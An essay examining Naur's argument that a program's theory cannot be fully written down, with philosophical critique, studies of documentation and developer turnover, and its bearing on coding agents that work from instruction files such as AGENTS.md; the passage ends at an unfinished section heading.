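# Programming as theory building, and what written instructions can tell a coding agent

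## What did Naur mean by the theory of a program?

Peter Naur (1928–2016) was a Danish computer scientist who received the 2005 Turing Award for helping to define the programming language ALGOL 60. He gave *Programming as Theory Building* as the keynote address at the Euromicro 84 conference, and a journal published it in 1985. In it, he argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding, in their own heads, of how a program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory. He considered the code and the documents secondary products that cannot carry all of it.

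Four decades after Naur's paper, many developers hand programming work to coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for reading and writing files and running programs. An agent starts each task from written material, with no colleague's memory to draw on. If Naur was right, an agent cannot learn everything about a program from that material, however much of it there is.

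### Text production and theory building

Naur used "programming" to mean the whole activity of designing and implementing a solution, in which people match part of a real-world activity to symbol manipulation that a computer can perform. The real-world activity changes, so the program has to change too, and Naur counted these later modifications as part of programming. He thought the usual view of programming was wrong about them.

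Naur questioned the expectation that changing an existing program should be much cheaper than writing a new one. This expectation comes from the usual view of programming as text production, in which programmers produce a program, a manual and perhaps a specification (a document stating what the program must do). Anyone can edit a program's text, but Naur replied that this makes changes much cheaper only if handling text is the main cost. Other complicated constructions don't support the expectation either. In practice nobody modifies a television receiver, and owners who want a different building often find it cheaper to demolish the old one and start again. Naur also did not think that programmers could avoid the problem by making programs flexible in advance, because someone has to design, implement, test and describe each flexible feature, and whether it proves useful depends on future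 events.

Naur called his alternative the Theory Building View. In this view, the programmers' theory of their particular program comes first, and program texts, user documentation and specifications come after it. Dave (2023), in *Dave's Paper Notes*, warns against the common misreading that Naur considered learning to program a kind of theory building. Dave also passes on a comparison with a complicated board game, where the manual contains the rules but the "theory" of the game is what an experienced player has in their head.

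### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur rested his case on two pieces of experience, either his own or reported to him by people with first-hand contact.

The first concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can execute. Group A had written one for a language L on computer X, and it worked very well. Group B had to write a compiler for a modest extension of the language, L + M, on computer Y, and decided to start from group A's work. Under a contract between the two groups, group A would supply full documentation, including annotated program texts and much written discussion of the design, and would give personal advice.

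During the design phase, group B sent group A its proposals for adding the extensions to the compiler. In several major cases, the proposals ignored facilities that the compiler's structure already provided and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and could suggest simple solutions that stayed entirely within the existing structure, and with their help group B got the compiler it wanted.

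Thin documentation does not explain the episode. Group A had written about the neglected facilities at length, and group B, which Naur describes as highly motivated, had the text in hand. (He does not report how carefully they had read it.)

Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler and worked on it without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it entirely ineffective. So the same documents served tolerably well while their writers were available to help, but badly afterwards. This comparison is rough, because the programmers had also changed and a decade had passed.

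Naur's second case is a large real-time system for monitoring industrial production. Its producer adapted each delivery to the customer's sensors and display devices, and each installed program had about 200,000 lines. The producer's programmers who installed the system and found faults in it had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. To diagnose faults, they relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and they could not think of any further documentation that would help them.

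Other programmers ran the individual installations. They had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they still regularly got into difficulties. When they consulted the fault finders, it turned out that they hadn't adequately understood the existing documents, and the fault finders easily cleared up the problem.

Naur concluded from these cases that "at least with certain kinds of large programs" continued adaptation and correction depend on knowledge held by a group of people who stay closely connected with the program. He was right to limit the claim, since his evidence was two anecdotes, without names or dates, about systems that were large for their time. The anecdotes do make clear the problem he wanted to explain, which was that competent people who had the documents still made mistakes that others, who had worked closely with the program, could see immediately.

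### Theory in Ryle's sense

Naur borrowed a notion of theory from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle to describe the second group's knowledge. Ryle used the word more broadly than scientists do. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he says that a housewife measuring a floor to see whether a carpet will fit is theorising, in an unambitious way. Once she has finished, she can lay the carpet the right way round and explain to her husband why it goes there. A historian's account of a battle also counts as a theory in this sense.

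Ryle distinguished building a theory from having one by comparing a theory to a farmer's path. The farmer digs, carts gravel and rolls the ground to make the path, and can then stroll along it. Similarly, a person still building a theory stumbles, but someone who has it can move about in it without effort and explain any part of it on request. There are halfway stages, where someone has a theory but is not yet fully comfortable with it.

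Naur's summary starts with a distinction between intelligent and intellectual activity. Someone who tells jokes or fishes well acts intelligently, in that they meet certain standards, notice and correct lapses, and learn from the example of others. None of that requires following rules. Rules can themselves be followed well or badly, so if intelligence consisted in following rules, it would take further rules to follow the first ones, and so on without end. Intellectual activity requires more than skilled performance. A person who has the theory of an activity can do it, and can also explain it, justify their actions, answer queries and argue about it.

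In Naur's essay, the theory of a program is the knowledge that lets someone change the program well, explain and justify each part of it, and answer questions about it. That knowledge includes facts about the code, but a list of those facts would not be enough.

Naur gave the example of a student who can recite Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. To have the theory, the student must also understand how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other situations of the same kind. Naur thought that nobody can state criteria for this kind of similarity, just as nobody can for the similarity between two faces, two tunes or the tastes of two wines. He concluded that a program's theory cannot be put into rules, even in principle. This conclusion goes beyond what he took from Ryle, whose housewife can state her results, and it is open to argument.

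Barn and Clark, who re-appraised the essay for software engineers in 2011, connect Naur's theory with tacit knowledge, the kind people have when they can ride a bicycle but cannot say how. The comparison captures only part of the idea, because a programmer who has the theory is also unusually good at explaining the program when asked.

### Where the theory goes beyond the documents

Naur named three areas in which the programmer's knowledge goes beyond what is in the documents. To illustrate them, suppose that a group of clinics uses a program to book appointments. A receptionist on the phone with a patient can hold a free appointment for ten minutes while the patient looks for a diary.

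**How the program maps onto the world.** A programmer with the theory can say which aspect of the world each part of the program text corresponds to, and where and how any aspect of the world enters the program. In the example, she knows that the hold exists because of telephone calls, and that the program leaves out things such as the patient's journey to the clinic. Nearly everything in the world is irrelevant to a given program, and Naur held that only someone who understands the wider world can decide what is relevant.

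The programmer can explain why each part of the program is as it is. For example, the booking program might never delete a cancelled appointment because the clinics charge for late cancellations and patients dispute the charges months later. To justify a part, the programmer may cite a design rule, an estimate or a comparison with alternatives. But somebody chose that rule and judged that it applied here, and Naur thought that this last judgement always depends on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge.

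A programmer who has the theory can respond constructively when people want the program to do something new. Suppose the clinics decide to keep Saturday mornings free for vaccinations, with no named patients. The programmer may notice that such a morning resembles a long hold, since in both cases the time belongs to nobody yet but must not be given away. The change is then small. A newcomer might instead add a special marker for vaccination mornings and check for it in every part of the program that handles appointments. For Naur, the likeness is between aspects of the world, here a telephone call and a Saturday morning, and no limited set of criteria will capture it.

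### Decay, death and revival

Both versions of the vaccination change would work. Naur argues that a modification usually has many solutions that are correct as text and behaviour. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches stuck onto it, but only a person with the theory can tell which is which. Even calling a program "simple" or "well structured", on his account, means comparing it with other texts that might have produced the same behaviour, and those texts exist only in the programmer's understanding. Programs decay, in Naur's explanation, because people without the theory keep choosing changes that work today but make the next change harder, as happened to the compiler over ten years.

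Naur put the point in terms of a life cycle:

- A program is alive while a team that has its theory remains in control of it, and in particular of all modifications.
- It dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results for years. Its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.
- Revival means that a new team rebuilds the theory.

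A program stays alive only if new programmers learn its theory, and Naur did not think they could do so by reading. He thought they had to work closely with people who already have the theory, as a student learns to write or play an instrument by practising under supervision. Those people should also discuss with them how the program relates to the world around it and where its limits lie. For the same reason, he objected to managers who treat programmers as replaceable components of an industrial process. He wanted programmers to have permanent positions and a status like that of engineers or lawyers.

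Naur claimed that reviving a program, which means rebuilding its theory, is "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. He expected this to sound unreasonable, and added that the situation would probably be rare, because an organisation would hardly give a dead program to people who knew nothing at all of what the first team had thought. For the cases that do occur, he made the weaker claim that revival is costly at best, and that the new theory may differ from the old one and so fail to fit the program text in places. The new programmers will feel torn between keeping to the existing text, however obscure, and following the theory they are forming. He recommended that they discard the text and solve the problem afresh, which he thought more likely to produce a viable program at no greater cost.

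Naur also said that a theory in a person's head has no natural parts or order, and that the person presents it in response to questions. A document is then one such presentation, and its writer had to guess what readers would ask.

### What a coding agent starts from

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine which continuation it produces, and these weights contain whatever the model has learned about programming languages, libraries and common designs. A coding agent is such a model with some ordinary software around it. In *What is agentic engineering?* (2026), the developer Simon Willison uses the working definition that "agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and reserves "coding agent" for agents that can both write and execute code. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's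 Gemini CLI.

The loop Willison describes in *How coding agents work* is fairly simple. The surrounding software sends the model standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's task. If the model's reply contains a request for a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model is stateless. It retains nothing between calls, so its record of even its most recent actions is the conversation that the software resends.

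One run of an agent is a session. A session on an existing program has these things to work with:

- the model's weights, which training fixed before the session began and which the session leaves unchanged;
- the standing instructions and the text of the task, plus anything the developer types along the way;
- an instruction file, if the project has one;
- the repository, meaning the project's stored code, tests, comments and history of changes, which the agent opens piece by piece;
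- the output of its tools, such as error messages and test results.

Everything on the list after the weights is text, and most of it consists of artifacts, meaning writing that remains when its author is no longer present. The agent has nothing from earlier sessions except what was saved outside the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take in at once. Two things carry knowledge between sessions, the instruction file and a set of plain-text notes that the agent writes for itself. The notes cover the user's preferences, corrections, project decisions and where to find outside information. The start of their index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads with each new session. Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default, and OpenAI's documentation page for it, *Memories*, advises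 teams to keep required guidance in the instruction file or in checked-in documentation. An agent with such notes does not start entirely from nothing, but the notes are still another document. Willison says that models do not learn from past mistakes, but that coding agents can if people deliberately update the instructions and tools.

Most teams would do that updating in the instruction file, a text file that the software places in the agent's input at the start of every session. The most common shared format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to the format's website, *AGENTS.md*. The file is ordinary Markdown, a light way of formatting plain text, and has no required fields. Codex reads such files before doing any work and by default limits their combined size to 32 kibibytes, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Anthropic, whose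 own format is CLAUDE.md, recommends staying under 200 lines, because longer files use up context and the model follows them less reliably. It also warns that the agent treats the contents as context and may not follow them strictly.

For the clinics' booking program, a short instruction file might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md

Booking service for a group of clinics. Python, PostgreSQL.

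## Commands
- Install dependencies: `make setup`
- Run all tests before committing: `make test`

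## Conventions
- Store times in UTC. Convert to local time only in `views/`.
- Never delete rows from `appointments`.
  Set `status` to `cancelled` instead.
- New ways of reserving time belong in `holds.py`.
  Do not add columns to `appointments` for them.
```

A specification, by contrast, states what a program or a single change must do. Somebody writes it before the code or separately from it. For the vaccination mornings, it might read: "Staff can reserve a clinic's Saturday morning. Patients cannot book individual appointments in a reserved morning." An agent may receive a specification as its task or find one in the repository.

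The format's website suggests including "anything you'd tell a new teammate", and Anthropic recommends writing down whatever one would otherwise have to explain again. Naur would have accepted the comparison with a new teammate but doubted that written instructions were the solution, since he thought the teammate learns by working next to people who have the theory. He also thought it hardly conceivable that anyone would face a program with nothing but its documents. A coding agent is ordinarily close to that situation, and returns to it with every session. The developer who sets the task can answer questions and reject bad proposals, as group A did for group B. How much this helps depends on whether the developer has the theory and how often the agent works unattended.

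The sample file has two different gaps. The first is that it forbids deleting appointments but gives no reason. The reason is unrecorded knowledge, which somebody on the team could supply by adding a sentence about disputed charges. The second gap concerns the last rule. To apply it to the vaccination mornings, an agent must recognise that keeping a Saturday free is a "way of reserving time" in the sense the team intended. The team could add that example to the file, but the next unforeseen case would raise the same difficulty. If Naur was right, some of what the team relies on here is inexpressible knowledge, which no finite set of statements could convey to a reader who lacks it. Writing more down would help with the first gap but not the second. For the second, the team would need to keep people who have the theory involved in the changes, unless an agent can build enough of a theory for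 itself.

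## Does Naur's argument show that the theory cannot be written down?

Naur's two cases are about documents that failed. His claim that they were bound to fail depends on an argument, which he spread over several pages and never set out step by step. It goes roughly like this:

1. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
2. Nobody can state criteria for that kind of resemblance, any more than for the likeness of two faces or two tunes.
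3. Someone who has rules must still apply them intelligently, and that ability cannot consist entirely of further rules.
4. Therefore no document can express the theory.

Naur makes the claims about resemblance himself, but he takes the claim about rules from Ryle and relies on it when he discusses how programmers justify their code. The conclusion that the theory cannot be written down is broader than these premises, which are about rules and criteria. Documents also contain examples, diagrams, stories about past mistakes and answers to earlier questions.

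### Does a good change depend on seeing a resemblance?

Naur's premise is plausible within the limits of his claim. He had in mind changes in what a program does for its users, and he restricted the claim to certain kinds of large programs. Some other changes hardly require a programmer to ask what they resemble, such as correcting a misspelt message in the clinics' booking program or moving the program to a newer version of a library.

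The premise depends a good deal on the word "well". Naur judged the quality of a change by how it fits the theory of the program, so it is partly true by definition that only someone with the theory can make good changes. A fairer test would use something that people without the theory can also observe, such as how much work the next few changes take. By that test, a newcomer could do well with a theory of their own, as long as it was coherent and fitted the code. The premise then shows that a programmer needs a theory of the program, but leaves open whether it has to be the original team's.

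### Can anyone state the criteria?

Naur supports his claim about criteria only by comparing programs with faces, tunes and the taste of wine. These comparisons help him less than he suggests. Ryle had also written about faces, and he called describing a face in words a rarer ability than recognising it, which implies that some people can do it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi also used faces in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi described a police technique in which a witness chooses noses, mouths and other features from a stock of pictures until they make up a fair likeness. The witness could not have listed criteria for the face, but other people can now use the likeness to look for the person. Polanyi did not think this refuted him, because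 the witness still has to match the pictures to a memory and cannot explain how. Musicians have long written tunes down, and a trained player can perform one from the page without having heard it.

In programming, people can often state a particular resemblance once they have noticed it. The likeness between a telephone hold and a Saturday morning kept free for vaccinations fits into one sentence: both take time out of ordinary booking without yet giving it to a patient. What the team cannot do is write down in advance every resemblance that future demands will make important. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

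- For every new demand, there is some statement that would explain how it resembles what the program does.
- There is some statement that would explain, for every new demand at once, how it resembles what the program does.

Naur has good grounds for denying that one statement could cover every demand, but he gives no reason to doubt that each demand has its own explanation. His compiler case suggests that each does, because group A explained to group B, proposal by proposal, how the extensions could use the existing structure, and presumably did so in words.

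Naur could answer that explaining a resemblance afterwards does not give someone the ability to notice the next one. That seems right, and Ryle's argument about rules helps to explain why.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle was attacking a view that he called the intellectualist legend. According to this view, an intelligent action always consists of two operations, in which a person first considers a proposition about what to do and then acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that he had in mind propositions such as recipes and other instructions, so his argument bears fairly directly on documents. It goes like this:

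1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable instruction, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering an instruction is itself something that people do well or badly. They may think of the wrong one, or misjudge how it applies.
3. So the person must first consider another instruction, about how to consider the original one.
4. The same is true of that instruction and of every one after it, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
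5. People do act intelligently. The supposition is therefore false.

Ryle identified two points where the regress starts. A person has to pick the one maxim that matters from thousands that don't, and then fit it to a situation, which it is too general to describe in every detail. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy may still be a poor general.

An example from an earlier lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946), is closer to group B's situation. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and recites them correctly but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim the position calls for or how to follow it. Ryle also adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion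 follows. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More statements of the same kind will not help, because he lacks the ability to move from premises to conclusion.

The clinics' instruction file has the same difficulty with its rule about new ways of reserving time. The team can add that any period without a named patient counts as reserved. Somebody then asks whether that includes public holidays, when the clinics are shut and there is no time to reserve. Another rule can settle that, but it will also contain general words that somebody will have to apply.

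The regress is a good reason to think that a document works only for a reader who already has some ability the document does not supply. But this is true of every document, and people do learn to cook dishes from recipes. If the regress showed that documents cannot convey the theory of a program, it would also show that they cannot convey anything. Naur needs the further premise that, for programs in particular, the documents and a competent programmer's general abilities are not enough to produce the theory.

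Ryle does not supply this premise, and parts of his work count against it. In *The Concept of Mind*, he says that a person who has a theory is prepared to state it, aloud or in writing, and that an intelligent person taught this way comes to have the theory too. He adds that stating a theory is only one use of it, since someone who has mastered Euclid can also solve new problems and answer objections. Ryle is less consistent in the lecture, where he holds that one can always in principle give the reasons why a skilled person tends to succeed, but also that experts in mathematics or tactics can only show what they know by exercising it. Naur took his notion of a theory from the passages about people who can explain what they know, but his pessimism about documents fits better with what Ryle wrote about skills.

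### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction. *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson 2001) defends the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On this view, to know how to swim is to know, about some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. If this view is right, skill consists in knowing facts, and it seems that a document can record facts.

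They object that Ryle's two premises do not produce a regress. The first is that doing anything employs knowledge of how to do it, which is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, unlike a clumsy man who trips. The second premise is that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating the fact. But a driver who brakes at a red light need not contemplate the light intentionally, and unintentional contemplation requires no further knowledge how, so the regress stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* also reports an older reply by the philosopher Carl Ginet, who denied that contemplation is necessary. A person leaving a room can turn the knob automatically and still be using the knowledge that this opens the door.

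Defenders of Ryle have since rebuilt the argument. Noë (2005), in *Against Intellectualism*, suggests that a closely related version succeeds, though he does not defend Ryle's own. Later versions start from intelligent performance, whether or not it is intentional. Applying the right fact at the right moment can be intelligent even when it is unintentional, so the regress starts again. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, says that Stanley and Williamson's account remains "highly contested".

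Whether skill is a kind of factual knowledge matters little for documents, because classifying it that way does not make it any easier to pass on in writing. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows a fact about a way to swim but may still be unable to swim. Philosophers who agree with Stanley and Williamson that skill is factual knowledge often answer that the learner does not yet know the fact in a practical way, a notion critics find obscure. But anyone who accepts this answer also accepts that a person can hear or read a true statement of the relevant fact and still lack the skill.

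According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese compares representing a task practically to having a computer program for it, which breaks the task down into operations that the system can already perform. If that is right, whether instructions are enough depends on what their reader can already do. For example, "Fold in the egg whites" is enough only for a cook who already knows how to fold.

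### What a capable reader can get from a text

So a document need not contain the skill of using it. It only has to prompt a capable enough reader, and its writer can choose the contents for that purpose. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics makes this reply about Naur's compiler, arguing that if its structure offered simple ways to add features, somebody could have written documentation that led readers to them.

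Another defence of Naur is that reading cannot replace practice. A programmer commenting on Naur calls his claim that nobody can pass on a theory in full "a little weak", and restates it using a comparison with snowboarding. Nobody learns to snowboard from a book, but someone who has read one may come to see why it recommends lowering their centre of gravity after falling over a good deal. I think most programmers would recognise this, but it is a weaker claim than Naur's, because a newcomer can practise on a program without anyone from the original team, by running it, changing it and seeing what breaks.

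Examples are another way round the lack of criteria, and Naur's own source for the Newton example shows how they work. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, discussed how students learn to use Newton's law in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He treated "force equals mass times acceleration" as a pattern that takes a different form in each kind of problem:

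- For a body in free fall, it becomes mg = m d²s/dt², where m is the body's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, s is the distance fallen and t is time.
- For a simple pendulum, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt², where l is the pendulum's length and θ is its angle from the vertical.

A student can know the general law by heart and not know which form of it applies to a new situation. Students learn this by working through problems until they can see how a new one resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn thought scientists make discoveries in the same way. Galileo, for example, learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as similar to a pendulum.

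Kuhn called these model solutions exemplars. Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* notes that they can replace explicit rules. Naur took from Kuhn the point that rules cannot capture similarity, and concluded that documents cannot capture it either. Yet *The Concept of a Paradigm*, an overview of Kuhn's ideas, observes that exemplars typically appear in books and papers. A physics textbook is a document, and its worked problems help to teach similarity without stating criteria for it.

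A software team could do something similar by writing up past changes: what users asked for, what someone proposed, why a reviewer rejected it and what the team did instead. Group A's reviews of group B's proposals would have been good material, though Naur doesn't say whether anyone kept them.

Examples are limited too, because any finite set of them fits more than one rule. A reader given the telephone hold and the vaccination morning might conclude that a hold is any time without a named patient, or any time that staff set aside provisionally. Only the second rule covers an appointment that staff are keeping for a named patient until a test result arrives. Apprentices also learn from a finite number of cases, but someone who has the theory can see their mistakes and choose the next example to correct them. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess without hearing the rules, by watching other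 people's moves and noticing which of his own they reject. A writer can anticipate common mistakes, but cannot respond to one that a reader makes years later.

### Unrecorded and inexpressible knowledge

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and found that none succeeded from published articles alone. The successful ones had personal contact with people who already had a working laser. One obstacle was that certain electrical leads had to be short. Some builders got this right by copying a working layout, without knowing that the length mattered. Once someone understood why the leads had to be short, the requirement was easy to write down.

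In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. People could write down relational tacit knowledge, but they keep it secret, don't realise that anyone needs it or find it too laborious to record. Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies. Polanyi gave a rule for balancing a bicycle that relates the curve of the rider's path to the angle of imbalance and the square of the speed, but no rider can apply it in time. Collins points out that people might manage if the bicycle fell much more slowly, as in low gravity. Collective tacit knowledge is what people pick up by living in a society, such as how to ride in a particular city's traffic, and Collins sees no way of putting it fully into rules.

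Relational knowledge corresponds to unrecorded knowledge about a program, only some of which is easy to record. A team could explain why it rejected every alternative it considered, but few teams would spend the time, and fewer programmers would read the explanations. Somatic limits hardly matter, because programmers usually have time to consult a text while changing a program, so the popular comparison between programming and riding a bicycle exaggerates the obstacle.

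Collective knowledge is the best candidate for knowledge that cannot be written down, but a reader who lives in the same society already has most of it. A new programmer at the clinics does not need a document explaining what a telephone call is, or why patients resent losing an appointment. So even if Naur is right that only someone who "understands the whole world" can decide what is relevant to a program, an experienced newcomer may already have the necessary understanding.

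Each of Naur's three areas and two cases involves a mixture. The entries below are partly conjecture because he doesn't describe the documents in detail.

| | Unrecorded, cheap to record | Unrecorded, costly to record | Possibly inexpressible |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the program maps onto the world | Holds exist because of telephone calls | Everything the team left out, with reasons | A sense of what matters in a clinic |
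| Why each part is as it is | Patients dispute late-cancellation charges | Every alternative the team rejected | Judging that a design rule applies here |
| How to respond to new demands | Extensions the team already expects | A worked solution for every likely request | Noticing a resemblance that nobody foresaw |
| The compiler | Which facilities suit which extensions, if the documents left this out | Worked designs for many possible extensions | Group A's ability to spot a bad patch at once |
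| The monitoring system | Points that operators often misunderstand | Every known fault and its diagnosis | The fault finders' judgement about an unfamiliar fault |

The right-hand column lists abilities, and the other two list information. Nobody can write down an ability, but a reader may still develop one from the right information and enough practice. Documents therefore cannot guarantee that a reader will gain these abilities, but showing that readers cannot gain them from documents at all would require further evidence.

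### Was the compiler's documentation at fault?

Group B overlooked facilities that group A had documented at length. Naur inferred that the text was not enough to convey the deeper insight into the design. codepoetics interprets the same episode as a problem of salience, in which group B had the same information as group A but did not know which parts were relevant to the task. Collins uses a similar category, mismatched salience, for cases in which two parties attend to different things without realising it, so that one doesn't know what needs saying and the other doesn't know what to ask.

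Ryle also distinguishes the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession". He imagines that he has memorized a list of road distances. He could recite how far Oxford is from Henley, but if someone told him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he couldn't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Group B may have known the compiler's facilities in this way, able to describe them if asked but not to think of them while designing an extension.

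It is hard to say whether the problem lay with the documents or their readers. The documents evidently described what the compiler could do, but group B had to start from the new features M and work out which facilities would support them. A chapter organised by likely extensions might have led them to those facilities, or they might have read it and still proposed the same patches. Finding out would require giving comparable groups different documentation for the same task, and Naur had only one group and one set of documents.

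I lean towards the more hopeful reading because group A's corrections were simple and they worked, and group B went on to produce the compiler it wanted. In each instance, the people who had the theory could say what was missing, though they could not so easily pass on their ability to notice that something was missing.

The monitoring system supports much the same view, since the fault finders easily cleared up what other programmers had misunderstood in the documents. The fault finders could think of no further documentation that would help them, but after years on the system they were poor judges of what would have helped anyone else.

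### Is revival impossible or just expensive?

Naur's two statements about revival are hard to reconcile. He calls it "strictly impossible" from documentation alone, but a few lines later he calls it "at best costly", which implies that it can be done.

Perhaps the warning about cost applies only to teams that inherit some knowledge from their predecessors, which Naur thought was usual. Or perhaps he meant that a new team cannot recover the same theory but can build a different one that more or less fits the program. Naur's wording somewhat supports the second interpretation. He describes building a theory to fit an existing program text as difficult, frustrating and time-consuming, which suggests that people sometimes manage it.

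If he meant only that the original theory is lost, the impossibility matters less than it first appears. Naur explains having a theory in terms of what a person can do with the program, so a new team that can do those things has a theory of it, whether or not that theory matches the first team's. He concedes that similar problems are likely even when an evolving team keeps a program alive, because its members differ in competence and background and the team has to replace people who leave. If close contact doesn't reliably reproduce the same theory, it is unfair to demand that documents do so.

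A summary of Naur on the site *Solo Dev Musings* describes revival from documentation alone as "extremely costly", without mentioning that he called it impossible. This understates his claim, but it is closer to what his argument supports. Whether revival costs more than starting afresh, as he expected, depends on the program, the documents and the new team.

### The claim that survives

Naur's argument does support a narrower claim about documents written in advance. Nobody who documents a large program can foresee every demand it will face, or how each will resemble what the program already does. Whoever changes the program has to recognise the resemblance, and no finite set of instructions can do all of that for them. A writer can help readers develop this ability, especially by giving reasons and worked examples along with the rules, but no document can ensure that they develop it. A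 reader who has misunderstood may not realise it until an unsuitable change is already in the program.

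## How well have human teams managed with documents alone?

Since 1985, researchers have collected much more evidence than Naur's two anecdotes, but hardly any have studied the exact situation he described, in which a competent team receives a program and its documents and has nobody to ask. Most studies look at what programmers do when they can choose between a document and a colleague, or at what happens to software after people leave.

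### Documents or colleagues

LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, studied developers at Microsoft through eleven interviews and two surveys, answered by 104 and 176 software engineers. The interviewees could talk in detail, without notes, about their product's architecture, its history and who was responsible for which part. They had never written most of this down, except on a whiteboard.

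Their colleagues then had to recover it. Of the engineers, 66% said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem for them, the highest share for any of the 19 possible problems they were asked about. Understanding someone else's code was a serious problem for 56%, but only 17% had serious trouble with code they had written themselves a while ago. Naur would have predicted that difference, although the figures are self-reported.

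To understand a piece of code, the engineers looked at the code first. On average, they spent 42% of their time on this work reading source code, 20% using a debugger and 16% looking at the history of changes. If that failed, they asked a teammate in person. Most avoided design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date. Interviewees said that people wrote these documents to organise their thoughts and get a review, then hardly looked at them again, but survey respondents said their teams kept 51% of them up to date. LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile the two accounts.

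Newcomers read the design documents more than established members did. They also usually got a mentor, often the person who had been with the code longest, and some carefully chosen bugs to fix. This is close to the apprenticeship Naur recommended, with documents as a supplement.

Developers who finally got an answer from a colleague very rarely wrote it down, so the next person had to start again. Adding a comment to the code meant submitting a change, which could trigger a review and a test run. Some developers also doubted that their understanding was authoritative enough, or worried that a comment under their name would make them the expert. None of these reasons was that the answer couldn't be put into words, and the developers had usually just heard it explained.

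In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched 17 developers at the same company in 90-minute sessions and sorted the information the developers sought into 21 types. The developers turned most often to colleagues, particularly with questions about design, such as why someone had implemented the code in a certain way, what the program was supposed to do and what a change would imply. All but two put off decisions because they lacked design knowledge, and sometimes the only person who had it was away. One developer complained that when long design meetings ended in a consensus, "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that".

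Two of the developers did have design documentation, a user interface prototype and a parser grammar. It answered some of their questions, but they still asked colleagues when they doubted its accuracy.

Some of the unanswered questions had little to do with Naur's theory. Venolia (2010) charted the outcomes of this study's searches in the slides *The Next IDE*. Developers who wanted to know what code had caused a particular program state put the question off more often than they answered it. A colleague may not know the answer either, and somebody has to find it by experimenting with the running program.

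Both studies took place in one company, where colleagues sat close by. People who can easily ask a colleague have little reason to struggle with a document, so their habits are weak evidence of how well they would manage with documents alone.

### What happens when people leave

At a national space research centre, six of the ten participants in *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) said that their teams lost knowledge about past failures because developers frequently joined and left. Senior staff passed on this knowledge one to one, but the people they told then left as well. An engineer in the pilot study said that senior colleagues had too little time to write down what they had learned, and that it was hard to extract lessons from the existing documents.

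If people who leave a project take knowledge that the documents don't contain, the software should get worse after they go. Audris Mockus tested this in 2010 on one large commercial project. According to a review by Aranda (2011), *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, recent departures were associated with a higher probability that customers would report defects. New arrivals were not, perhaps because newcomers start with simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organisational change accounted for over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though its technical complexity mattered more.

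Other researchers got different results. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (2015), examined five open-source projects, including Rails and jQuery. For each module, they compared how much code newcomers and leavers had changed with the density of bug fixes. They found that it was the activity of newcomers to the project that harmed quality. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015), repeated Mockus's analysis with data from Google Chrome. After adjusting for how many people shared the code, they unexpectedly found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects.

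Together, these results are inconclusive. Naur's view is consistent with harm from departures, because the theory leaves with the people, and with harm from newcomers, because they don't have the theory yet. The Chrome result is harder to reconcile with his view. But all three results are correlations, and their turnover measures don't account for the quality of a team's documents, which would be needed to test his claim about documents.

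Authorship may also be a poor measure of who understands the code. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) points out that developers learn about code by reviewing other people's changes, which earlier estimates of knowledge loss left out. Including reviewers lowers the estimated risk from turnover. This is partly because the calculation counts every reviewer as having knowledge of the code, but interviews with developers do support the idea that they learn from reviews.

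### Attempts to write the theory down

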